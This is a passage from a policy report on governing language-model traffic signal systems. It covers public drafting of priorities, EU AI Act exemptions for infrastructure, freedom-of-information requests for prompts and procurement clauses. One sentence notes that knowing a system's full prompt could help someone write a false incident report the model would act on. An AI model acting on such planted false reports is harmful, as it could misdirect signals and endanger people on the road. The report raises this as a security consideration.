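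*The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm closer to local values, and warns of "participation fatigue" when repeated consultations change nothing. Each person in the project spent several sessions over a year building a model, so a city would need to be sure it intended to use the votes before asking residents to do the same.

### Principles drafted by the public

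In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the instructions for a language model. Their method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges pairs of answers against written principles and developers train a model on those judgements. Controllers trained on a language model's comparisons learn in much the same way, so a city could adapt the procedure to let residents write the controller's goal.

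A sample of 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and unusable proposals, which left 275 statements. They then looked for statements that appealed across camps. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and each statement got a score:

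score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose 900 people in a city mostly drive and 100 mostly walk, and the software sorts them into those two groups. If 90 percent of the drivers and 20 percent of the walkers support "keep Main Street moving", that statement has 83 percent support overall but scores only 0.18. "Give people enough time to cross", with support from 85 percent of drivers and 95 percent of walkers, scores 0.81. The researchers' cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would qualify.

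The public's list of principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and included a principle about being adaptable and accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list lacked. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's in all nine social categories tested, and was about as capable and helpful.

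*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly addresses this, because a large group can't outvote a smaller one that the software has identified. But it doesn't protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. If 20 wheelchair users are in a group of 500 and all of them reject a statement that everyone else supports, the group's agreement is still 96 percent.

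Huang and colleagues also screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without the screening had produced poor data. A city that did the same would exclude many of the older residents who most need a longer crossing time. Consulting people about traffic signals may be easier, since they can describe a bad crossing without knowing what a language model is.

Conflicts between principles are a more serious problem. The researchers added each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model, and they say these choices need much more human input. A chatbot can often be both friendly and accurate, but a traffic signal can't give the same 20 spare seconds to two streets. A list that says "keep buses moving" and "protect slow walkers" without ranking them therefore leaves the main decision to the model. *C3AI* (2025) also notes that nobody had yet investigated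 how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle in its list. A traffic simulation could at least measure that by counting who waits.

### Statements drafted with AI

Other researchers use a language model to draft a position that a divided group can share. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe one such system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the statement with the best predicted support, then revises it in response to the members' criticisms.

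The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. The revised statements also took account of minority criticism. This is a promising way to draft statements quickly for many groups at once.

Wide approval of a priority statement can be a warning sign, though. "Keep Main Street moving while keeping pedestrians safe" would probably do well in such a process because it is so vague. A system that searches for wording everyone accepts may find the wording that leaves the most for the model to interpret. The city could reduce this risk by asking groups to respond to simulated waits for each street as well as the draft. Group members also write to a machine instead of talking to one another, so a driver may never hear a blind neighbour explain why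 the order of the signal phases matters.

### Simulated residents

A city might be tempted to have a language model answer for residents who never come to meetings. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well this can work. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The model's answers matched the participants' answers 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

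That is impressive, but the researchers had to interview everyone first. A city most wants to simulate the people it has failed to reach, and for them the model would have only a description such as "night cleaner, 52, lives outside the city". In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) compared four models prompted in this way with 3,200 people. The models tended to answer the way outsiders imagine a group's members would, and made those members sound more alike than they are.

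The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of AI in welfare decisions in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A model trained largely on the public's writing could easily misjudge the people affected in the same way.

A city could use simulated residents to test whether its questionnaire makes sense, or to suggest objections that staff have missed. To learn what night cleaners want, it could send someone to ask them at the bus stop at 5 a.m.

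## What AI laws and public registers require of traffic systems

A city usually doesn't have to consult people like the night cleaners. A law could require it to record whom a signal system affects, publish the system's priorities, or explain the result to anyone who asks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties like these on many public uses of AI, but exempts infrastructure from the most relevant ones.

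### When a signal system counts as high-risk

The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Point 2 of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system that decides which street gets a green light first is therefore high-risk under point 2 only if it is a "safety component".

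The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote that definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency qualify only if their failure would endanger health and safety.

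A conflict monitor meets the first test. A model that only ranks priorities doesn't, because its purpose is to share out green time. Its status therefore depends on what happens when it fails. If a fault leaves the cross street without a green for 20 minutes, the conflict monitor and the clearance times still work, but an ambulance may be stuck in the queue, and people may give up waiting and cross on red.

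The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would probably classify such a model as high-risk. Its examples include AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, and a control system that gives some road users priority over others. According to the draft, a malfunction in the priority system could cause gridlock, crashes or delays to ambulances. The draft excludes an analytics tool that suggests ways to improve traffic flow but doesn't trigger changes itself.

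The draft's general test is stricter than its examples suggest. Under the test, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A vendor could argue that the signal controller is that backup. But the Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the new definition became law, and that definition depends only on whether failure would endanger people or property. The examples therefore seem a better guide than the general test.

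A vendor also can't avoid the rules by putting the ranking in one program and the signal timing in another, because the draft treats linked components as a single system. The table applies this to the designs described earlier, assuming the rules cover the city's road authority at all.

| System | Does it change the lights? | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that suggests changes to engineers, such as Mateo or Project Green Light | No | Not high-risk |
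| Language model that picks phases or adjusts a controller's settings | Yes | High-risk |
| Language model that ranks priorities for a separate controller | Yes, through the controller | High-risk as part of the whole system |
| Language model that labels traffic examples for training | No, it stops before the controller goes live | Unclear for the model; high-risk for the controller |

In the last case, the language model's judgements would still matter legally, because they are training data for the controller and the Act sets quality criteria for data used to train high-risk systems.

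Systems that work like Traffic-R1's daily routine, in which a model proposes a timing plan and experts approve it, are also hard to classify. Under the draft, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so adding an "approve" button wouldn't by itself exempt a system from the rules. But the model doesn't trigger the timing change itself. A regulator would probably want to know how often the experts reject or alter a plan.

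Neither test covers a system that correctly follows a bad priority. If a council tells the system to favour cars, and pedestrians wait two minutes as a result, the system has not malfunctioned. Under the draft, a component designed only to prevent non-physical harm, such as an infringement of rights, is also not a safety component. A filter that capped unfair waits might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even if those rules covered the controller it restrained.

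### Only "critical" road authorities

The European Commission would narrow point 2 further by applying it only to systems used by a "critical entity", an organisation that a national government has identified under a 2022 EU directive on the resilience of essential services. A large city's road authority might be one. If a small town's road authority is not, the town could run the same product at a similar junction without any of the high-risk duties.

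Residents may struggle to find out which rules apply. According to the draft, a critical entity can require a supplier to meet the high-risk standards without revealing its own status. This secrecy protects sensitive infrastructure but makes it harder for people outside the road authority to tell whether the authority is breaking the law.

A court could reject this reading. In point 2, "critical" comes before "digital infrastructure", not before "road traffic". The draft also describes the infrastructure as assets needed to provide an essential service, which could include a set of signals even if no government had listed the operator. But the heading of point 2, "critical infrastructure", supports the Commission's reading, as does the Act's stated concern with failures that endanger people on a large scale. The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and only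 the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

### Three exceptions for infrastructure

Even when a traffic system is high-risk, the Act exempts it from three duties that would help residents understand its priorities.

The first is the fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's text of *Article 27* exempts high-risk systems under point 2 from the duty to carry out this assessment before use. For other high-risk uses, a public body has to identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, and what it will do if those risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. The Act therefore doesn't require a city to assess a signal system this way, though the city may choose to. Doing so would mean considering the effects on children, slow walkers and people on the cross street.

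The second is the right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask what role a high-risk system played in it and what its main elements were. Systems under point 2 are again exempt.

The third exception concerns registration. Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in an EU database, and public bodies must register their use of them. For systems under point 2 of Annex III, the European Commission's *Article 49* instead requires registration at national level, and does not say that the national register must be public. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells providers of these systems to contact their national authorities.

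A provider can claim that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must still register the system in the EU database. This rule has no exception for infrastructure, so a traffic system said to pose no significant risk could appear in the EU database while a high-risk one did not. The entry would contain little information, however, because the Digital Omnibus removed the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt.

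### Reasons for the exceptions and against them

Security is the most obvious reason to keep infrastructure out of a public database, since a list of the AI systems that run a country's power grid, waterworks and traffic signals would help an attacker. The type of harm may also explain the exceptions. Legislators put infrastructure on the high-risk list because a breakdown could hurt many people at once, and testing and monitoring address that danger better than explaining a red light to one person.

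Security is a fairly strong reason to keep infrastructure systems out of a public register, but the Act already has a more limited solution for police and border systems, which it registers in a secure, non-public section of the EU database that the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Legislators could have done the same for infrastructure. Security is a much weaker reason for dropping the impact assessment, because a city could assess who waits longer without publishing anything about its network.

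*Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines how well such assessments protect people's rights, particularly those of vulnerable groups. For traffic signals, the exception matters most for these groups. A short crossing time barely affects most people, but it can stop someone who walks slowly from using a street at all. If an assessment were required, the city would at least have to consider that person before buying the system.

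The right to an explanation would help less. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and a 90-second wait would rarely qualify. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge automated decisions without meaningful explanations, but it is thinking of decisions such as those about credit, insurance and housing. A resident at a crossing would find the average and longest waits of everyone who crosses there more useful than an explanation of one red light.

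### The remaining duties and their dates

Providers of high-risk traffic systems still have to manage risks, document the system, design it so that people can oversee it, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, which here usually means the city or its traffic police. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
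- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, report serious incidents, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk
- keep automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them

The rule on input data could help uncounted pedestrians. If a system is meant to reduce everyone's delay but its sensors miss many of the people crossing, its data is hardly representative. However, under the rule, whether data is representative depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. If the stated purpose is to improve vehicle flow, data on vehicles alone may be enough.

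The duty to inform people has no exception for infrastructure, but a red light may not count as a decision about a particular person. As a precaution, a city could put up a sign at the junction with a link to the current priority statement.

A city can also take on the provider's heavier duties if it connects a general-purpose language model to its signals and so turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. Under the amended rules, the original provider must normally hand over documentation, describe known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A model company could put that restriction in its terms, and a city that went ahead anyway would have to show that the system was safe with little help from the company that built the model.

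None of these duties applies to traffic systems yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Providers and deployers have longer to comply for systems already on the market before that date. If the systems are intended for public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly in the meantime.

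The extra time applies to every unit of a given type and model, including units sold later. If a vendor sold the first unit in 2027, a city could install the same system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, even though the duties would have applied to new designs for more than a year.

Replacing the system's language model could well count as a significant change of design, especially if the new model responds differently to the same priority. Rewording the priority statement probably wouldn't count if the vendor built the system to accept new statements, so a city could reverse its priorities without bringing the deadline forward.

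### Federal rules that stop at the city limits

In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers traffic signals more explicitly than the EU Act does. It presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it performs safety-critical functions in critical infrastructure, and it lists traffic control systems as an example. Federal agencies had a year to start testing such systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them, providing human oversight and a way to appeal, and asking users and the public for feedback. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these practices.

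The memorandum binds only federal agencies, as does its companion on purchasing, M-25-22. The National Park Service would have to follow the memorandum for an AI signal on one of its own roads, but a neighboring city would not. A city could still copy the memorandum's list, which includes an impact assessment and public feedback, neither of which the EU Act requires for signals.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and publishes the result. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for review, explanation and human involvement. The directive doesn't apply to Toronto's or Vancouver's traffic signals, because cities are not federal departments. It also concerns administrative decisions that affect a person's rights, privileges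 or interests, such as a decision on a visa or benefit, and a signal timing plan doesn't fit that description well.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to cities because its definition of a governmental entity includes local government. It bars these bodies from using AI for social scoring and restricts how they identify people from biometric data. They must also tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, but that rule is aimed at things like chatbots and probably does not cover someone waiting at a red light.

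The Texas Act also prohibits anyone from deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, including on grounds of disability or age. An unequal effect alone doesn't prove intent. A Houston official who ordered a system to make wheelchair users wait would presumably break the law. An official who wrote "keep traffic moving" probably wouldn't, even if wheelchair users waited longer because no sensor detected them. The state attorney general enforces the Act, and residents can't sue under it.

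### What public registers show

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public algorithm registers in 2020. Each is a website where the city describes some of the AI and other software it uses, in language meant for residents. Entries typically cover a system's purpose, data, human oversight and risks, and say whom to contact.

One of the first entries in Amsterdam's register described how cars with cameras scan number plates, software checks whether each parked car has a right to be there, and an inspector reviews cases where no payment appears. The entry usefully shows who makes the final decision. It includes no weights because the system doesn't trade one group's time against another's.

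An entry for a traffic signal could follow the same pattern and still omit the information residents most need. It might give the purpose as "improving traffic flow", list the cameras and state that engineers supervise the system. That description would fit both Plan A and Plan B at the invented junction, even though pedestrians wait far longer under Plan B. No register appears to publish the prompt or the weights behind a live traffic signal.

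The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires more technical detail. A public body describes why it uses a tool, how the tool fits into its decisions, what model and data the tool relies on, and what could go wrong. The standard is mandatory for central government departments and some other national bodies, but optional for councils, which run most traffic signals in England. A council that uses it could complete those descriptions without quoting its priority statement.

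A register could close this gap with a few more fields: the exact priority statement and the date it last changed, the version of the language model, the groups the system counts, and each group's average and longest wait. A clerk could fill in the first two in minutes. The city would have to measure the waits, but it needs those measurements anyway to tell whether its priority works.

Entries also go out of date. If operators reword the statement every week but someone updates the register only once a year, a resident could read about a priority that operators have already replaced.

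### Asking for the prompt

If no public register includes the priority statement, a resident can request it under freedom of information laws. These laws generally cover recorded information that a public body holds, and a written prompt is recorded information.

Journalists have already obtained prompts this way. In March 2025, *New Scientist* published exchanges with ChatGPT that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had in his official role. Later that year, reporters from Cascade PBS and KNKX, two public broadcasters in Washington State, used the state's public records law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. These were officials' conversations with a chatbot, not instructions to infrastructure, but a priority typed by a traffic engineer seems to be just as much a public record.

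The vendor's built-in prompt is harder to get. The city may never have received a copy, and the vendor can call it a trade secret. In the UK, a council can withhold information if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Information a contractor holds on the council's behalf counts as the council's, though a prompt the vendor uses for all its customers might not. In the United States, the federal Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to cities, so access depends on state law.

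A requester in the UK may have a better chance of getting information under the Environmental Information Regulations, which cover policies and plans likely to affect factors such as noise and emissions. A priority for a whole town's traffic could well be among them, and the regulations require public bodies to presume in favour of disclosure.

Security is the other likely ground for refusal, because someone who knew the full prompt might find it easier to write a false incident report that the model would act on. That risk could justify withholding the parts that describe data connections and checks, but hardly an instruction such as "prioritise the north-south direction", which any driver on the cross street could work out by timing the lights.

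The prompt alone may not reveal much, since the same sentence can produce different waits under different models. A better request would also ask for the model version, any numerical weights, the simulation results and the measured delay for each group. But these laws give access to existing records and don't normally require a city to do new analysis. If nobody has calculated how long pedestrians wait, the city can truthfully reply that it has no such record to release.

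## What purchasing rules and contracts can secure

A city with no record of how long pedestrians wait could have required its supplier to keep one as part of the contract. A contract can also require the supplier to show the city its built-in prompt, or to get the city's agreement before changing the language model. A city has the most leverage to get these terms before it signs, when its staff may be thinking mainly about price and reliability.

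### Priorities that arrive with the product

If a town buys a signal system that is set by default to reduce vehicle delay, and nobody changes the setting, the town puts drivers ahead of pedestrians even though its council never discussed doing so. Its engineers may not know that the product has other settings.

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) traces this problem to the purpose of purchasing law, which is to secure a good price and fair competition. Usually only losing bidders can challenge a purchase. US federal law also exempts contracts from the public notice and comment it requires when agencies make rules. An agency may therefore have to consult the public if it writes a priority itself, but not if it buys a product with that priority built in.

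Mulligan and Bamberger give an example from the US food stamp programme. In 2002, the Department of Agriculture barred several grocers with East African Muslim customers from the programme because software had flagged their sales as likely fraud. The warning signs included round-dollar amounts and large purchases made minutes apart, but these customers often shopped in groups and ordered halal meat by the dollar. The software was based on the assumption that fraud looks the same in every community. Mulligan and Bamberger consider the choice between one model for everyone and separate models for different groups a policy decision. Measuring congestion by vehicle speed in a traffic signal system also assumes that a junction works well when cars move quickly.

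Agencies often can't say what they have bought. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study that filed records requests about six programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied the algorithm and details of its development, and most had no record of what problem the program was meant to solve.

Most road agencies will face this question as buyers. Egge, Tate and colleagues (2026) catalogued more than 60 uses of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs*, a report for Louisiana's transport department. They expect most state transport agencies to acquire AI from vendors, and they call purchasing frameworks "a critical governance mechanism". Their forecast fits the signal products now on sale. The Federation of American Scientists says that purchases fix such choices for years and that some contracts last a decade or more.

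A town without a traffic engineer might do better with a vendor's default priority that has been tested at hundreds of junctions than with one it sets itself. But the town still needs to know what the default is and whom it delays.

### Ready-made clauses and guidance

A city can start from existing texts. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are the most detailed. In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies led by the city of San José, offers a template vendor agreement and the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, which vendors fill in. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-22, covers federal purchases of AI. The UK government's guidance on buying AI, including its AI Playbook of 2025, is only advice, but the Procurement Act 2023 binds English councils.

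| Text | Does it bind a city? | Objectives | Model updates | Audit | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | Only if the city puts them in a contract | Supplier documents them | New documents and a new assessment after a major change | Once a year and after a major change | Supplier hands over logs and data |
| GovAI templates | Only if the city adopts them | Vendor describes options and defaults | Depends on the wording the city adopts | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
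| M-25-22 | No, federal agencies only | Agency states the results it wants | Vendor gives notice of new AI features | Agency monitors performance | Terms on moving data and models elsewhere |
| Procurement Act 2023 | Yes, above a value threshold | At least three performance indicators in contracts over £5 million | Public notice of larger contract changes | Yearly check against the indicators | No specific rule for AI |

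The EU clauses don't mention prompts, and neither the memorandum nor the UK Act sets a rule for them. A city shouldn't assume that "settings" or "documentation" includes the text the vendor gives the model.

The EU clauses require the supplier to document "what the system is designed to optimise for", but this doesn't give the city a right to change that objective. The city fills in the annex on the system's intended purpose, though, and could put its priority statement there. An unplanned change that altered that purpose would then count as a "substantial modification", and the supplier would have to assess the system again.

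The word "unplanned" creates a loophole. A supplier could replace its language model without a new assessment if it had listed future models among its planned changes, although it would have to describe those changes in advance. A city could close the loophole by stating that any change of language model counts as substantial.

Three optional EU clauses are especially useful for traffic signals. They require the supplier to help with a fundamental rights assessment, help explain decisions to the people affected, and let the city publish the documentation in a register. The AI Act makes exceptions for infrastructure in these areas, so a city could use its contract to restore much of what the law leaves out.

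Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, finds that the clauses contain too little to protect an inexperienced buyer. The annex on accuracy is blank and the one on robustness nearly so. A buyer skilled enough to fill them in would hardly need the model clauses, while a weaker one would probably accept the vendor's wording and become a "rule-taker". A city buying an assistant such as Mateo would probably start from the light version of the clauses, which is for systems that are not high-risk and has no default terms on audits or registers.

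This criticism is largely right, though a blank annex also lets a traffic engineer fill in specific requirements. Under "accuracy", a city could require an average pedestrian wait of no more than 40 seconds, the figure Cambridge, Massachusetts, already uses.

The GovAI Coalition grew out of agencies' difficulty bargaining with vendors. Vendors were reluctant to tell San José about privacy and data use, and staff elsewhere had the same trouble, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies met in November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the coalition had more than 150 by March 2024.

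The coalition's fact sheet has vendors "describe all configuration options and default settings". For a signal system, an honest answer would reveal the built-in priority and the alternatives, but a vendor's answer could be as vague as a register entry. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the fact sheet because there was little evidence about how vendors produce such disclosures or how agencies use them. A city that relies on the answers should make them part of the contract, so that a false one is a breach.

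The UK's performance indicators carry more force because councils must publish them, along with a yearly assessment. But a council could comply with the Act by choosing average vehicle speed, equipment uptime and repair time, none of which measures how long pedestrians wait.

### What the Shanghai police asked for

The Shanghai traffic police's *用户需求书* (2026), a requirements document for suppliers, describes in unusual detail what a large buyer wants. It covers a system upgrade that also includes e-bike inspections and enforcement cameras. For signal control, the police specify open language models such as DeepSeek-32B, installed on their own network. Earlier accounts of Shanghai's "large model" left its design unclear, but the requirements show that by 2026, at least, the police were buying language models.

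When a queue blocks a junction, software fills in a prompt template with the layout, the queues, the state of the signals and the rules. The model proposes several responses, such as 10 more seconds of green in one direction. A scoring program scores each proposal by how closely it matches what officers did in similar conditions, and the developers train the model on the highest-scoring ones.

The model is therefore meant to imitate the police. If officers habitually cleared cars first and left pedestrians waiting at the kerb, the model would learn to do the same, and the choice would not appear in any priority statement. One habit is written down, as a sample rule to control the secondary road first, which presumably means holding back side-street traffic before intervening on the main road.

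To control traffic across a whole district, officers would set goals on a screen and choose a prompt template. The police's example is a priority statement telling the model to keep the inner lanes moving while a crowd leaves a large event, and to close the outer ring to traffic. The document shows only that the police want this feature, not that it runs on live signals, but it is the clearest sign so far that a city intends to control its signals with plain-language instructions.

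When the supplier prepares alternative phase plans for a junction, the plans must be safe for people crossing. Plans that meet this requirement score higher the more smoothly traffic runs in simulation. The measures for comparing results before and after a change include alerts, hours of congestion, traffic flow, speed and a congestion index, but none for pedestrians.

On roads with a strong rush-hour direction, drivers going the other way get more protection, because the system should flag a weakness if their delay rises by more than 20 percent. The police could have set a similar threshold for people waiting to cross. They had the bargaining power and technical knowledge to ask for it, so a vendor can't be blamed for leaving it out.

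The requirements also contain two safeguards that other cities could copy. For signals near expressway exits, officers can adjust and approve a plan before it reaches the controllers. The supplier must also keep every version of the knowledge that directly affects those plans and make it possible to restore any earlier one. However, the passage on blocked junctions includes no approval step and describes a closed loop in which the model's output goes to the signal platform.

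### A small town's purchase

San Anselmo, California, has an AI controller at its busiest junction. The equipment cost about $30,000, including $25,000 for cameras, and running it costs $12,000 a year, according to Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic*. A $250,000 county grant pays to extend the system to all 12 of the town's signals and covers two years of service. After that, the town will owe about $56,000 a year at the quoted rates.

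The vendor, Roundabout Technologies, did the first analysis of its own product. The town's assistant public works director called the data imperfect, and the town is repeating its traffic study to get a fair comparison. The reported time saving covers only drivers and averages about 5 seconds for each of the 65,000 vehicles a day.

### Six clauses for a priority statement

Neither purchase secured everything a city would need to control a written priority. The following draft would cover the main points:

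1. Only the city's transport director may change the priority statement, and the council must approve any version that lasts more than 30 days. Operators' temporary instructions expire within 24 hours. The supplier's own instructions to the model may not override the city's.
2. The supplier keeps a dated log of every priority statement, supplier prompt, numerical weight and model version, with the name of whoever made each change. The city receives a copy the same day.
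3. The supplier gives 60 days' notice before changing the language model, runs the city's test cases and traffic simulation on both versions, and waits for written consent. Urgent security repairs may go ahead at once, with the tests to follow within a week.
4. Every month, the supplier reports the average and longest waits at each junction for pedestrians, cyclists, bus passengers and people in other vehicles, with separate figures for the cross street.
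5. The city may publish the priority statement, the log, the test results and the waits. The supplier may ask the city to withhold the supplier's own prompt or code, but must give a reason.
6. At the city's request, the supplier restores the previous version within an hour. Each signal controller also holds a conventional timing plan that works without the supplier's software, both during the contract and after it ends.

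Vendors will probably object that some of these terms expose trade secrets or cost too much, and a small town may have to accept weaker terms.

| Clause | Trade secrecy | Cost | What a small town might settle for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Editing | Weak objection: the statement is the city's own text | Very low | A written promise that the vendor's prompt won't override the town's |
| 2. Log | Serious for the vendor's prompt, weak for the rest | Low: software can record changes | Dates, model versions and the town's own statements |
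| 3. Model changes | Weak: notice reveals no code | Moderate: staff must review the tests | Two weeks' notice and a right to refuse |
| 4. Results | Weak: anyone with a stopwatch can measure a wait | Highest, if sensors miss people | Hand counts at the worst crossings twice a year |
| 5. Publication | Serious for the vendor's prompt, weak for the rest | Very low | The right to publish the town's statement and the waits |
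| 6. Rollback | Weak | Low if the old plan stays in the controller | The old timing plan only |

The main dispute over secrecy is about the vendor's prompt, which may contain months of work that a competitor could copy. The vendor could show the prompt to the city's engineers in confidence, and the city could publish a plain description of any priorities in it. Disclosure to a public buyer has a precedent in a July 2025 US executive order on ideological bias in AI, which lets vendors meet a federal transparency requirement by disclosing a language model's built-in prompt.

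If a vendor won't let the city read its instructions to the system even in confidence, the city can use the simulation to test for a hidden priority. It could enter a statement that strongly favours pedestrians and see whether their waits fall. If nothing changes, either the vendor's instructions override the city's or the system can't adjust signals for pedestrians at all, and both are good reasons not to buy it.

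The model tests are cheap. Running 300 test cases five times on both an old and a new model takes 3,000 answers. Based on what Zhao and colleagues spent on about 20,000 comparisons, this would probably cost a few dollars at most with a small model, so staff time would be the main expense.

Measuring waits by hand costs more. If two people observe a junction for four hours at $40 an hour each, one visit costs $320. Two visits a year to each of San Anselmo's 12 signals would cost $7,680, or about 14 percent of the annual service fee. The town could start with the three or four crossings that people find hardest to use. If the vendor's cameras already track pedestrians, the monthly report should cost much less.

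Clause 3 has a drawback for the city too, because refusing updates can leave it with an older model that makes more mistakes. A vendor that rents its model from a company such as OpenAI also can't promise to keep the old version forever, because that company decides when to retire it. This is why clause 6 includes a conventional plan. Running an open model on the city's own computers, as in Shanghai's requirements, avoids the risk of retirement because the city can keep a copy.

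Weak bargaining power is the hardest obstacle. If vendors hesitated to answer San José, a city of about a million people, they may reject a town's terms. A town's best ally is often the agency that funds the project. The Transportation Authority of Marin, which funded San Anselmo's expansion, could make reporting pedestrian waiting times a condition of every such grant, which would bind any vendor that wanted business anywhere in the county. Towns could also buy jointly or copy a larger city's contract. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to require vendor fact sheets before any contract award or renewal, so that each town would not have to negotiate for them.

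A town that can get only two of the six contract terms should probably choose access to results and the right to roll back. Neither requires the vendor to reveal its secrets, and together they let the town see who is waiting at its signals and return to the old ones if those waits are unacceptable.

### Pilots and free tools

These clauses help only cities that negotiate a contract. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government* discusses how local governments can review AI acquired without the usual call for bids. *Key Considerations for Responsible AI Procurement in the Public Sector*, a report based on interviews with public staff and purchasing experts, includes demonstrations, pilots and AI features added to existing agreements among its main topics.

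A city can acquire a signal system without a full tender. A free tool, such as the one Google provides to Boston, has no price to trigger one, and a pilot may be too small. In the European Union, the full tendering rules apply to a city's purchases of goods and services only at €216,000 or more, so a single junction at San Anselmo's prices would fall far below the limit. EU law forbids cities to split a larger purchase to avoid the rules, but a city may not know at the start whether it will expand a pilot.

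There are good reasons to keep pilots simple. A full tender for one junction could cost more than the equipment, and Egge and colleagues found that central approval requirements in some US states can hold back small experiments. But a pilot becomes a problem when it turns permanent without anyone deciding that it should. By then, the cameras are installed, staff know the software and the vendor's default has become the normal timing.

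A two-page pilot agreement could prevent this by including short versions of the six clauses and a date on which the junction returns to its old timing unless the city signs a full contract. A city using a free tool has less leverage over the terms but can stop using it at any time, so it mainly needs to keep its own record of which suggestions its engineers accepted and who waited longer as a result.

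AI is easier to miss when it is added to an existing product. A company that supplies a city's traffic software could add a language model in a routine update, under a contract written before such models existed. The DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* has a section on changes to AI after a contract is awarded. A simple rule for signals would be that any new AI feature stays off until the city switches it on.

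Whichever route a system takes, the city should measure pedestrian waits before the vendor installs anything, because it can't measure waits at the old signals afterward. The city can still add a reporting clause later.

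## How a resident can challenge a priority or its effects

Suppose a city measures pedestrian waits before and after it installs a new signal system, and a resident finds that the average wait at the crossing outside her home has risen from 20 seconds to almost 50. She now needs contestability, the practical ability of affected people to challenge a system and get it changed. A complaint form alone doesn't provide it, because the person who reads the form may have no power over the signals.

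### Four things to challenge

A resident could object to the city's priority statement, the model's interpretation of it, the wait at her own crossing, or a pattern of longer waits across her part of the city.

| Target | Example of a complaint | Evidence it needs | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The priority statement | "Keep Main Street moving" is the wrong aim, or nobody with authority approved it | The exact wording, the record of approval and the forecast waits | The city |
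| The model's reading | The model takes "moving" to mean only cars | The full prompt, the model version and its answers to test cases | The vendor, and the city if its contract secures copies |
| One outcome at one junction | People wait up to 109 seconds to cross outside the school | Timings at that crossing | The city, or anyone with a stopwatch |
| A pattern across neighbourhoods | People in the east of the city wait longer than people in the west | Waits at every junction, with road widths, traffic and population figures | The city and the vendor, if anyone has collected it |

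The easiest effect for a resident to prove is a longer wait at one crossing. If she timed 50 people under the old plan and 50 under the new one, chance would rarely shift the difference in average wait by more than about 10 seconds, so a 30-second increase would be clear. But she can time the old plan only while it is still running.

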